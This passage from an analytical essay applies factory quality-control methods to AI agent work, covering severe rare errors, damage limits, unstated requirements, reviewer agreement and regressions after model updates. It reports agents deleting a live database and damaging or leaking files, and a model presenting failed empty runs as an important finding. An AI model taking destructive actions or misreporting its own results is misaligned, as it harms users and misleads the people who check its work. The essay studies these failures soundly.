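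Forecasts of rare errors can also be too low for real requests. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts that people had sent to a chatbot and that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, in one example by a factor of about 60. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang used easy questions to forecast severe errors, and the forecast was too low for 17 of 21 models because hard questions made errors of every severity more common.

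Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split the training tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, forecast results on the large set from results on the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps.

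This kind of training could backfire, because a model that fails badly everywhere is also easy to forecast. In a trial without a safeguard, the forecasting error fell, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore let each risk score influence training only in the direction that would lower that score.

The results are preliminary. The trained models had at most eight billion parameters, the main tasks were artificial, and in the maze, ordinary training for better performance reduced the forecast error just as much. The method also needs examples of the rare inputs during training, so it can't help with a kind of task nobody has thought of.

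### Severity classes and limits on damage

Quality engineers can answer that factories never treated all defects as equal. Inspection standards class defects by seriousness, so a buyer can accept a few minor ones in a sample but reject the batch for a single critical one. Other industries set failure targets according to how serious the consequences are. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that target by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers have to support it by analysing the design.

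The imaginary firm could apply Deming's rule to each class of task separately. If an error could cost $10 million and a review costs $5, the threshold is one error in two million, so a person should review every task in that class. Reviewing ten such tasks a week would cost $50. But the firm has to recognise them in advance, and the task that wiped the database in the rebuilt Replit incident was an ordinary bug fix.

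Failure mode and effects analysis is a method for spotting such dangers before they cause harm. Engineers list the ways each step could go wrong and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. They traditionally multiply the three ratings into a score that decides what to fix first. The score can mislead when some failures do far more harm than others. A payment to the wrong account might score 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and a misspelt name 2 × 8 × 6 = 96, which puts the spelling first. A firm should therefore deal with the most severe failures whatever their score.

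Engineers may be able to foresee many agent failures. Of 72 incidents with real harm in Wang, Alam and colleagues' collection, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database. Five current models repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% when the researchers removed the hazard. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced harm for every model, to 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm at 83% or more.

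Limits on what an agent can do work even if nobody foresees the specific mistake. Suppose the firm's payment system blocks any loss above $10,000 without a person's approval. The one defect in 10,000 that would have cost $10 million now costs at most $10,000, and the average damage falls from $1,200 to about $201. Deming's threshold returns to 2.5%, and a record of 500 ordinary defects is again a fair guide to the average damage. The limit must apply to the total as well as to each payment, because otherwise an agent could make 1,000 wrong payments of $9,999.

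Making actions reversible also limits the damage from an error. A firm that can restore a deleted database from an hour-old backup loses an hour's work. Many firms and users evidently don't have this protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, and where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. About 17% of the reports involved leaks of secrets such as passwords, which a backup can't undo.

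Asking a person to confirm risky actions prevented all harm in Wang, Alam and colleagues' tests. It may work less well in an office, where someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests a day can tire as easily as a factory inspector.

Limits on damage are the strongest of the manufacturing responses to rare, severe errors because they change the distribution of harm instead of trying to estimate it. They also reduce what the agent can do. For example, removing an agent's access to the live database prevents it from deleting the database, but also from repairing it overnight.

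### Measuring the tail

To tell whether the costs are heavy-tailed, researchers would need the losses from a known number of agent tasks, including all the tasks that caused none. One firm would take too long to collect enough large losses, but insurers could pool their data. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of incidents that combines public reports with policyholders' private data. Researchers could then estimate the tail index from the largest losses, with a standard error of roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. If 25 large losses gave an index of 1.5, the true value could lie anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.1, which is too wide a range to tell whether the losses have a finite mean or variance. With 100 losses, the range would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.8.

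If the index were clearly above 2, firms could rely on defect counts and average costs. If it were between 1 and 2, an insurer with records from thousands of firms might still be able to estimate the average cost, but a single firm couldn't. If it were 1 or below, firms would have to limit the damage, because they couldn't estimate the average from any amount of past data.

The firm could test the factory's reply sooner by logging every action its limits blocked, having people decide which were mistakes, and estimating what each mistake would have cost. These estimates would show how heavy the tail of losses is without the limits, and the actual losses would show what remains with them. If the blocked mistakes included a few enormous ones while the actual losses stayed small, the limits would be preventing the most expensive errors. If the largest losses came from actions no limit covered,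 such as leaking data, the firm could not safely judge its agents by their defect rate.

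## Defects that depend on what the user wanted but did not say

Any reviewer would call a payment to the wrong account a defect. Much of what agents produce is harder to judge, because people rarely write down everything they want. A reviewer who sees only the request and the result has to guess what else the user wanted, and two reviewers may guess differently. Users leave these gaps partly through carelessness, but *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats them as a common feature of human language.

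### Conformance and fitness for use

Quality experts disagreed about what a defect is long before AI agents existed. Philip Crosby, who ran quality at the conglomerate ITT, defined quality in *Quality Is Free* (1979) as "conformance to requirements". He wanted managers to state requirements so clearly that nobody could misunderstand them, so that an output either conforms or doesn't. The engineer Joseph Juran preferred "fitness for use", which makes the user the judge. A shoe that matches its drawing exactly but gives everyone blisters is sound by Crosby's definition and defective by Juran's. Crosby's answer was that the company should officially change the drawing.

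David Garvin of Harvard Business School sorted competing definitions of quality into five groups in a 1984 article, *What Does "Product Quality" Really Mean?* Quality can mean an excellence that people recognise but can't define, the amount of some measurable ingredient, user satisfaction, conformance to a specification, or good performance at an acceptable price. Garvin thought a company needs several of these definitions at different stages. Market researchers find out what users want, designers turn that into measurable features, and the factory makes the product to the resulting specification.

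The international standard ISO 9000 defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". Implied requirements are those that follow from custom or common practice. An agent that invents a clause in a contract summary therefore fails a requirement, even if nobody told it not to. The definition is less useful when the people involved have different customs.

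A manufacturer can spend a lot on finding out what customers want because it has to do so only once per design. Suppose a car maker spends $2 million finding out how heavy a door should feel when it closes. If it then makes a million doors, the research costs $2 a door, and the inspectors who check those doors don't need to know anything about customers. An agent doing a one-off task has no such design. Someone has to decide what the result should be for that task alone, and the user may have spent ten seconds on the request.

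### One contract and three bosses

Suppose an employee of the imaginary firm uploads a 40-page contract and writes, "Summarise this contract for my boss." The contract is for software that costs $40,000 a year for three years. It renews automatically unless the firm gives 90 days' notice. It also lets the supplier raise the price by 8% at renewal and limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees, about $3,300. The agent returns half a page that correctly lists the payment dates, the notice deadline and each side's duties.

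| What the boss is about to do | What the summary needs | Verdict on the half page |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to sign | Unusual risks, above all the low limit on liability | Defective |
| Manage a contract already signed | Dates, payments and duties | Sound |
| Negotiate the renewal | The price rise and the firm's bargaining position | Defective |

A reviewer will pass the summary if they assume the boss has already signed and reject it if they assume the boss hasn't, even if they have read the contract and the request correctly. The firm could ask for a longer summary that serves all three purposes, but that would be defective for a boss with two minutes to read it.

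Suppose the firm gets many requests like this one, and the purpose is signing in 50% of cases, managing in 30% and negotiating in 20%. If reviewers guess the purpose in the same proportions, each passes the half page in the 30% of cases where they guess managing, so two reviewers disagree in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of cases. The firm might try to fix this as a factory would, by telling all reviewers to assume that the boss has yet to sign. They would then always agree with each other, but they would reject every half page, including the 30% that were what the boss needed. Their agreement with the person who asked would rise only from 58% to 70%.

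Some errors, such as naming the wrong supplier, are obvious defects whatever the user wanted. The larger the share of a firm's defects that are of this kind, the less it matters that users leave their purpose unstated.

### Changes that passed the tests

Software offers the best evidence on this, because programmers can compare automatic tests with the judgement of the people who decide what goes into a program. In a small comparison by METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real requests from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The requests had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent never saw the tests those programmers had written, and its work passed them 38% of the time.

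METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and found that none was usable by its project as it stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, one still got the main function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four.

One request asked for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. It gave the function's name and inputs but didn't mention documentation. In a project with hundreds of contributors, documentation is an implied requirement in ISO's sense, since everyone who works there expects it. Four submissions are a small sample, though. Even if projects could use half of the agent's test-passing work, METR would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four unusable. The reviewers also weren't the people who run the projects.

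METR (2026) answered that last objection in a larger study by recruiting four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software requests with automatic tests. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 requests and, for comparison, 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

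The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 changes, turning down 15 that their own projects already used. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 points below their test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

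Some of those rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. These were defective by anyone's definition, and better tests might have caught them. Others were wordy or ignored project conventions that the request hadn't spelled out. The 24-point gap therefore reflects both weak tests and unstated requirements.

The maintainers were experts judging work on their own projects, yet they accepted only 68% of the human changes that those projects had once accepted. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, because they rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Standards may also have risen since the projects accepted the changes. With only 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score of 50% between 42% and 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this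 uncertainty.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas programmers normally revise their work after a review, and clearer instructions would probably have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Newer models are hard to compare on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that it is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have been trained on the problems or their solutions.

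Tests can also reject work that the user would have liked. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. In METR's sample, maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 requests and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of them.

### Office work and an employer's standard

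Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a similar comparison on its own office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, from October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help.

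Epoch then graded the results on the same points it would use to judge an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these points on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

Hong (2026) reported the results of the second round in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The two leaders score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the index did not reflect a 17-point difference in how well they did what this employer wanted.

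Epoch's low marks have more than one cause. In October, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though Epoch had supplied many examples of its style, while a staff designer made a clean one for the same task. Nobody had written down how much information is too much for one chart, and the model didn't work it out from the examples. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that no employer needs to rule out in advance. It ran an experiment with such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

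Factory methods can still handle some of this work. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. They can do this because they make such charts often enough to have settled what a good one looks like.

The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best results on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work, but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources.

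The Center for AI Safety evaluates agents' work without needing a list of requirements. Its judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project and decide whether a client would be at least as well off with the agent's version. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. This method lets judges consider qualities that nobody listed, but it requires a finished professional version of every task, and a firm that already had one would not need the agent.

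### How often models guess right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often a model does what people want without being told. They call an instruction underspecified if it leaves out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent results are possible. They collected 20 plausible requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each instruction stated ten of the 20, and automatic checks recorded whether the model also met the other ten.

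In 41.1% of cases, three models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The chance that a given answer meets a given requirement would be higher than 41.1%, because in the other cases a model can still meet the requirement some of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average.

The models did best on format, such as opening with a short overview, where they met 70.7% of the unstated requirements. They did worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather, where they met 22.9%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from ISO's definition. Customs that apply everywhere appear throughout a model's training, but a model must notice the situation before it can meet an expectation that depends on it.

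Professional work has many requirements that the user doesn't state. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells AI training data, includes an example. A client named Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past August 2027, a deadline she couldn't have asked about because she didn't know it existed. A reviewer who checked the answer against her question would pass it, but an experienced tax adviser might not.

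Yang and colleagues used a language model to propose requirements from existing instructions and likely failures, then kept any that at least one of three people considered important. Because these requirements did not come from a particular user, the study shows how well models guess what somebody might want, which is easier than guessing which of several purposes one person has in mind. The three models it tested are old, and the strongest guessed best, so current models probably do better.

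Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for people who make a single request, because they can keep trying until they get one satisfactory answer. That applies to the employee with the contract, who can read the half page and ask for something else. It applies less when an agent works unattended and delivers a finished result, and it doesn't apply to Anna, who would have seen nothing wrong.

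### Asking first

An agent that doesn't know what the user wants can ask, and researchers tested this in several ways in 2026. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much agents would gain from receiving the missing information, depending on what the instruction had left out or made ambiguous:

| What was unclear | Gain in tasks completed (points) | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.4 | Agents use more tokens because they do more of the work |
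| The context | 8.0 | Agents use slightly fewer tokens |
| The constraints | 1.2 | Compliance with constraints rises by 4.5 points |

Constraints are rules about what the agent must not do, such as a rule against sending a confidential contract to an outside translation service. Clarifying the request helps least when a constraint is missing, perhaps because an agent can finish the task without noticing the omission. Yet breaking an unstated rule can do far more harm than leaving a task unfinished.

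An agent also has to recognise when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method of training agents to do this. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. If the test contained equal numbers of each, the agent asked unnecessary questions on about 18% of the clear ones. Suppose 300 of the imaginary firm's 1,000 weekly tasks are vague. At these rates, the agent would send the staff about 380 questions a week, roughly a third of them unnecessary, and would still guess on about 43 vague tasks.

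Asking the user more questions doesn't always improve an agent's work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software requests with missing details, where the agent could question a simulated user before starting. Performance often levelled off or fell as the agent asked more, while the burden on the user grew. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), agents questioned a simulated developer and then wrote a precise mathematical statement of what a program should do. The questions helped in some set-ups and not in others. The statements most often got worse in the part that defines a defect, which describes what must be true when the program finishes.

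A reference answer defined the simulated developer's goal precisely, but real people often don't know exactly what they want. The employee with the contract may not know why the boss wants a summary, and the boss may decide to renegotiate only after reading about the price rise. Experiments with simulated users can't show how often this happens.

Sometimes the fault is in the request, as Crosby would have expected. In one task from *Buildrix* (2026), a building engineering benchmark, agents collect weather data. All nine runs of Claude on the original request found the right data but failed because the graders wanted columns with each place's coordinates, which nobody had asked for. A manager who recorded nine defects and looked for their cause in the agent would have missed the fault in the request. Results improved greatly when requests followed a fixed structure that set out the objective,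 inputs, outputs and means of evaluation.

Telling the agents how an expert would do the work was less useful. In *Buildrix*, adding expert knowledge lowered the average score from 77 to 74. It raised the score in 40 of 142 matched pairs of runs and lowered it in 59, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents often lacked the user's idea of a good result. Of 361 clarifying questions an AI reviewer asked, 30% were about how someone would score the work and only 12% were about the output format.

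Deming's comparison of costs suggests when a question is worth asking. If answering takes $5 of the employee's time and redoing a summary costs $50, the agent should ask whenever there is more than a 10% chance that the answer would save a redo. In the contract example, even an agent that writes for the most common purpose is wrong half the time, so it should ask what the boss will use the summary for. It shouldn't ask about spelling or page margins, because it can usually guess them and they cost little to change.

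### Factory answers on a task done once

Quality professionals could object that factories have always dealt with customers who don't say what they want. In 1984 the Japanese quality researcher Noriaki Kano and colleagues described "must-be" qualities, which customers take for granted. Car buyers don't ask for working brakes and aren't delighted to find them, but they would be furious without them. To find such qualities, researchers ask customers how they would feel if a product had a particular feature and how they would feel if it didn't. If a customer expects the feature and would dislike its absence, the researchers have found a must-be quality that the customer didn't volunteer.

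A firm can run such a survey for contract summaries in general, though not for a single summary. It might learn that every boss expects to see the notice deadline, whatever the summary is for, and add that to its standing instructions. A tax firm could do the same with deadlines such as Anna's. Either firm would spread the survey's cost over many tasks, as the car maker spreads the cost of its research over many doors. But the survey can't show which of the three purposes this boss has, because that differs from one request to the next, and there is little to survey when the type of task is also new.

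StrongDM's hidden scenarios depend even more on repetition. They suit a program that thousands of people will use in the same few ways. For a document that one person will read once, someone would have to write a new scenario, such as "the boss reads the summary and notices the limit on liability." Writing that scenario requires knowledge that the request left out, and anyone who had that knowledge could put it in the request.

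The firm could still use scenarios to test the agent rather than the summary. It could write 30 vague requests, give each several possible purposes, and see whether the agent asks about the purpose when it matters. This would measure a habit that the agent needs on every one-off task.

Written records of preferences rely on the same preferences recurring across different tasks. A boss who always wants one page with the recommendation at the top will want it for contracts, budgets and insurance comparisons, so a note about this helps even on a task the agent has never done. Such notes will mostly cover style and format, though, which models already predict best. They are less likely to cover what the boss intends to do with a particular contract.

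Longer instructions can also do harm. Yang and colleagues found that models followed stated requirements less reliably as the number of requirements grew, with drops of up to 19%. Choosing which requirements to state, and leaving out those the model already met, raised accuracy by an average of 4.8% over ordinary methods and could shorten the instructions by 43%. But somebody has to find out which requirements the model already meets, and a new version may respond differently to the same instructions.

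Of these methods, only asking the requester before the work starts can find out what that person wants from this task. A quick draft can do the same for people who don't know what they want until they see it, as Wipro's short cycles did by letting customers try software early. Both take the requester's time, which the firm hoped to save by using agents. For small tasks, answering two questions and reviewing a draft may take longer than doing the work by hand.

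### Comparing reviewers with the person who asked

The fourth assumption of factory quality control is that an inspector can recognise a defect from the specification. A firm could test this for agent work by comparing its reviewers' verdicts with those of the people who made the requests. The maintainers in METR's study ran the projects but judged old requests, mostly made by other people, and Epoch graded the results of tasks it had set itself. Neither study shows how closely the verdict of an outsider who has only the request would match that of the person who made it.

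The test could run as follows:

1. After sending a request, the requester writes two sentences about what the result is for. The agent doesn't see them.
2. When the work is finished, the requester accepts or rejects it.
3. Two reviewers separately accept or reject it, using only the request.
4. The reviewers read the two sentences and judge the work again.
5. A month later, some requesters judge the same work a second time without seeing their earlier verdict.

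The firm shouldn't rely on the percentage of verdicts that match. Suppose requesters reject 100 of 1,000 results, and reviewers also reject 100, but only 50 are the same ones. The reviewers agree with the requesters on 90% of the results and report exactly the right defect rate. Yet half of the results they reject are ones that the requester wanted, and they miss half of those that the requester didn't. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

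κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each reject 10% of results at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement of 90% therefore gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test needs about 1,000 results because these would include about 100 rejections by requesters, enough to estimate the share that reviewers also reject to within about 10 points. With 200 results, there would be only about 20 rejections and the margin would be about 22 points.

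The rate at which requesters' second verdicts match their first is the best agreement anyone could expect from a reviewer. If requesters often contradict themselves, as the maintainers' rejection of their projects' own changes suggests they might, no reviewer can match them closely. If reviewers who see only the request agree with requesters about as well as requesters agree with themselves, the factory's assumption holds and the firm can trust its 50 weekly reviews. If reviewers come close only after reading the two sentences, the firm should collect a statement of purpose with every request, which takes far less work than a full specification. If the sentences make little difference, the firm can't learn its defect rate from reviewers and would have to ask the requesters.

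The answer will probably differ between the firm's tasks. Reviewers should have little trouble with matched invoices, because almost everyone who asks for them wants the same thing. For insurance comparisons, reviewers might agree with each other much more than with the customers, like the reviewers who always assumed that the boss had yet to sign.

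## What a model update does to past quality records

Suppose the imaginary firm has reviewed 1,000 tasks over 20 weeks and found 20 defects. Its reviewers judge the work much as the requesters would, and the mix of tasks has stayed the same. The firm can then expect about 2% of next week's results to be defective. On Monday it moves its agents to a new model. The 2% rate still accurately describes the old model's work, but the firm no longer knows how well it predicts the new model's.

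A past defect rate predicts a future one only if the same process produces both. A factory may keep a machine for years, while a firm that always uses the newest model may replace the main part of its process every couple of months.

### Four ways the process changes

A provider can release a new version and leave the old one available, so the firm chooses when to switch. It can also retire a version, after which every request to that version fails. Providers normally announce both kinds of change.

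Other changes come without warning. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite three bugs that Anthropic reported in 2025, which made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse although its interface had not changed. The bugs included errors that misrouted up to 16% of requests and a fault that put stray characters into the output. In the researchers' small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suspect a silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the failure could have been ordinary variation between runs.

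The firm also changes the process when it rewrites an agent's instructions or gives it different tools. Sometimes the provider changes the model's tools too. When Google updated its Antigravity agent in 2026, it renamed the tool for listing files and added two for searching them, which agents had previously done with typed commands. The earlier preview version was due to shut down on 5 October. Any instruction or test that used the old tool's name would have needed changing.

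Providers differ widely in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. For example, Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google publishes the earliest date on which a main model might shut down, and gives at least two weeks for previews, according to Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*. Microsoft's *model retirements* sets retirement at 18 months after launch, restricts a model to existing customers after 12 months, and allows shorter notice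 in an emergency.

### Late moves and broken applications

Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. The study matched 5,139 changes to official retirements by three providers, and 3,933 of these concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 by hand, and Kim used their verdicts to correct the totals, estimating that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date.

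| Provider | Moves made after shutdown | Share of those late moves that mentioned breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 89% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 66% | 19% |
| Google | 64% | 29% |

A late move doesn't always mean that something broke, because some of the applications were not in active use and some developers were only tidying a list of models. The breakage figures are also rough, since each is based on fewer than 50 changes.

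Developers who had longer notice of a model's retirement tended to move off it earlier. Each doubling of the notice period was associated with a drop of more than 60% in the odds of a late move. But this comparison covers only 13 retirements, and 97% of the moves away from one OpenAI preview model came late despite six months' notice.

Breakage here usually meant that requests failed outright, which people tend to notice. About 8% of the genuine moves involved a silent failure instead. In one breed-identification application, the error-handling code always returned "Golden Retriever".

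These figures don't show whether the replacement models did the work as well as the old ones, and few developers seem to have checked. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests.

### Better averages, worse tasks

An item-level regression is a task that an older model version got right and a newer one gets wrong. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) looked for regressions between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 questions that tested specialist knowledge, competition mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions. Each model answered every question 50 times with the same settings.

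Xu and Wu called a question reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant. To check the rule, they randomly shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, and the rule produced no false positives.

| Update | Type of question | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
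| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

They also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of nine comparisons. The average rose in six of them, but in those six, performance got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

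The shares would probably be lower for routine work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes fail, because a question that every version always gets right can't reveal a change. But they note that Toloka, in a test of 711 office workflows, also found individual tasks on which GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5.

Whether an answer is worse can depend on who or what uses it. The 3.9-point fall in the instruction-following score shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could stop working because of a change that a person reading the answers might never notice.

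Comparing one run per version is a poor way to find regressions. When Xu and Wu picked a single run of each question at random, answers went from right to wrong 175 times across the nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and another 115 reliable regressions didn't show up in the single runs.

An update can also change the inspector, because many software factories use a language model to judge results. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models the same instructions for grading how relevant a passage was to a search query, then compared the grades with people's. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash changed 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong, and moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini changed 28.0%. The smaller figure may partly reflect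 variation between runs, since the researchers checked only that the averages were stable.

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but it must be a share of all judgements. Losing 28% of the correct judgements would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by 20 points on one set of queries (from 56% to 36%) and by 21 on another (from 60% to 39%). The newer model therefore got wrong about half of the judgements that the older model had got right.

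The same update raised accuracy on both sets when the instructions used a rubric of detailed questions. Because an update's effect depends on the instructions, a firm can't rely on someone else's report that a new version is better or worse. If the firm's reviewer is a language model, updating the reviewer could make the recorded defect rate jump even though the agents' work hadn't changed.

### Predicting which tasks will get worse

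If the firm could predict the regressions, it could review those tasks and trust its records for the rest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested possible warning signs on six updates of small open models and six benchmarks. The signs included the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the same answer.

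No single method worked best for every type of task or every update. Confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics. On one multiple-choice benchmark, when researchers ranked questions by low confidence, a regression came above an unaffected question 82% to 85% of the time, but only if they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. When they ranked all the questions without this knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

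Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear gain, which was 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three more solved. Sending requests back also loses answers that only the new model gets right.

A firm that uses commercial models could not copy most of this. Several of the signs depend on internal data that providers don't share, and once a provider retires the old model, the firm can't send work back to that model.

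### The cost of a new baseline

The firm could instead measure the new version from scratch. Suppose it wants to tell a 2% defect rate from a 4% one. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of reviews it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two defect rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 1,140, which takes 23 weeks at 50 reviews a week.

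| Time available | Weeks | Reviews at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shortest notice for a preview model | 2 | 100 |
| Shortest gap between recent Claude Opus versions | 6 | 300 |
| Anthropic's minimum notice | 8.6 | 430 |
| Longest gap between recent Claude Opus versions | 10 | 500 |
| OpenAI's minimum notice for a specialised variant | 13 | 650 |
| OpenAI's minimum notice for a generally available model | 26 | 1,300 |
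| Life of Claude Opus 4.1 | 52 | 2,600 |

The gaps between versions come from Anthropic's earliest retirement dates for Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, assuming each date falls the same length of time after that version's release.

Building a baseline takes 23 weeks, so a firm that adopted every new Opus version would never finish one. If it kept the same version for a year, it would have 29 weeks to use the baseline but would miss any improvements in newer versions. Reusing the old control chart after an update wouldn't solve the problem, because the chart takes about seven weeks on average to signal a doubled defect rate, and the next version may be out by then.

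If a long record had already established that the old defect rate was 2%, the firm would need only about 480 reviews of the new version, or ten weeks, to detect a doubling. To tell 2% from 10%, it would need about 135 reviews of each version, which takes less than three weeks. An update that doubles the defect rate can therefore go unnoticed for months, though a much larger increase shows up fairly soon.

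The calculation also assumes that people do the reviewing. For invoice matching, the firm could save 1,000 old tasks with checked answers and have the new version redo them on a copy of the accounts. A program could score the results without using the weekly reviews. The 23 weeks apply to work that needs human judgement, such as the insurance comparisons. Reviewing enough of those alone would take longer, because they make up only some of the 50 tasks the firm reviews each week.

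### How much the old record should count

The firm doesn't have to choose between keeping its old record and throwing it away. It can count each old task as a fraction of a new one:

estimated defect rate = (w·x₀ + x₁) / (w·n₀ + n₁)

where x₀ is the number of defects in n₀ old tasks, x₁ the number in n₁ new ones, and w a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the old version had 20 defects in 1,000 tasks and the new one has 6 in its first 100.

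| Weight w | Old record counts as | Estimated defect rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 6.0% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 200 tasks | 3.3% | 1.8% to 6.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 tasks | 2.4% | 1.6% to 3.4% |

The range narrows as the weight rises, but the extra precision is genuine only if the old record deserves that weight.

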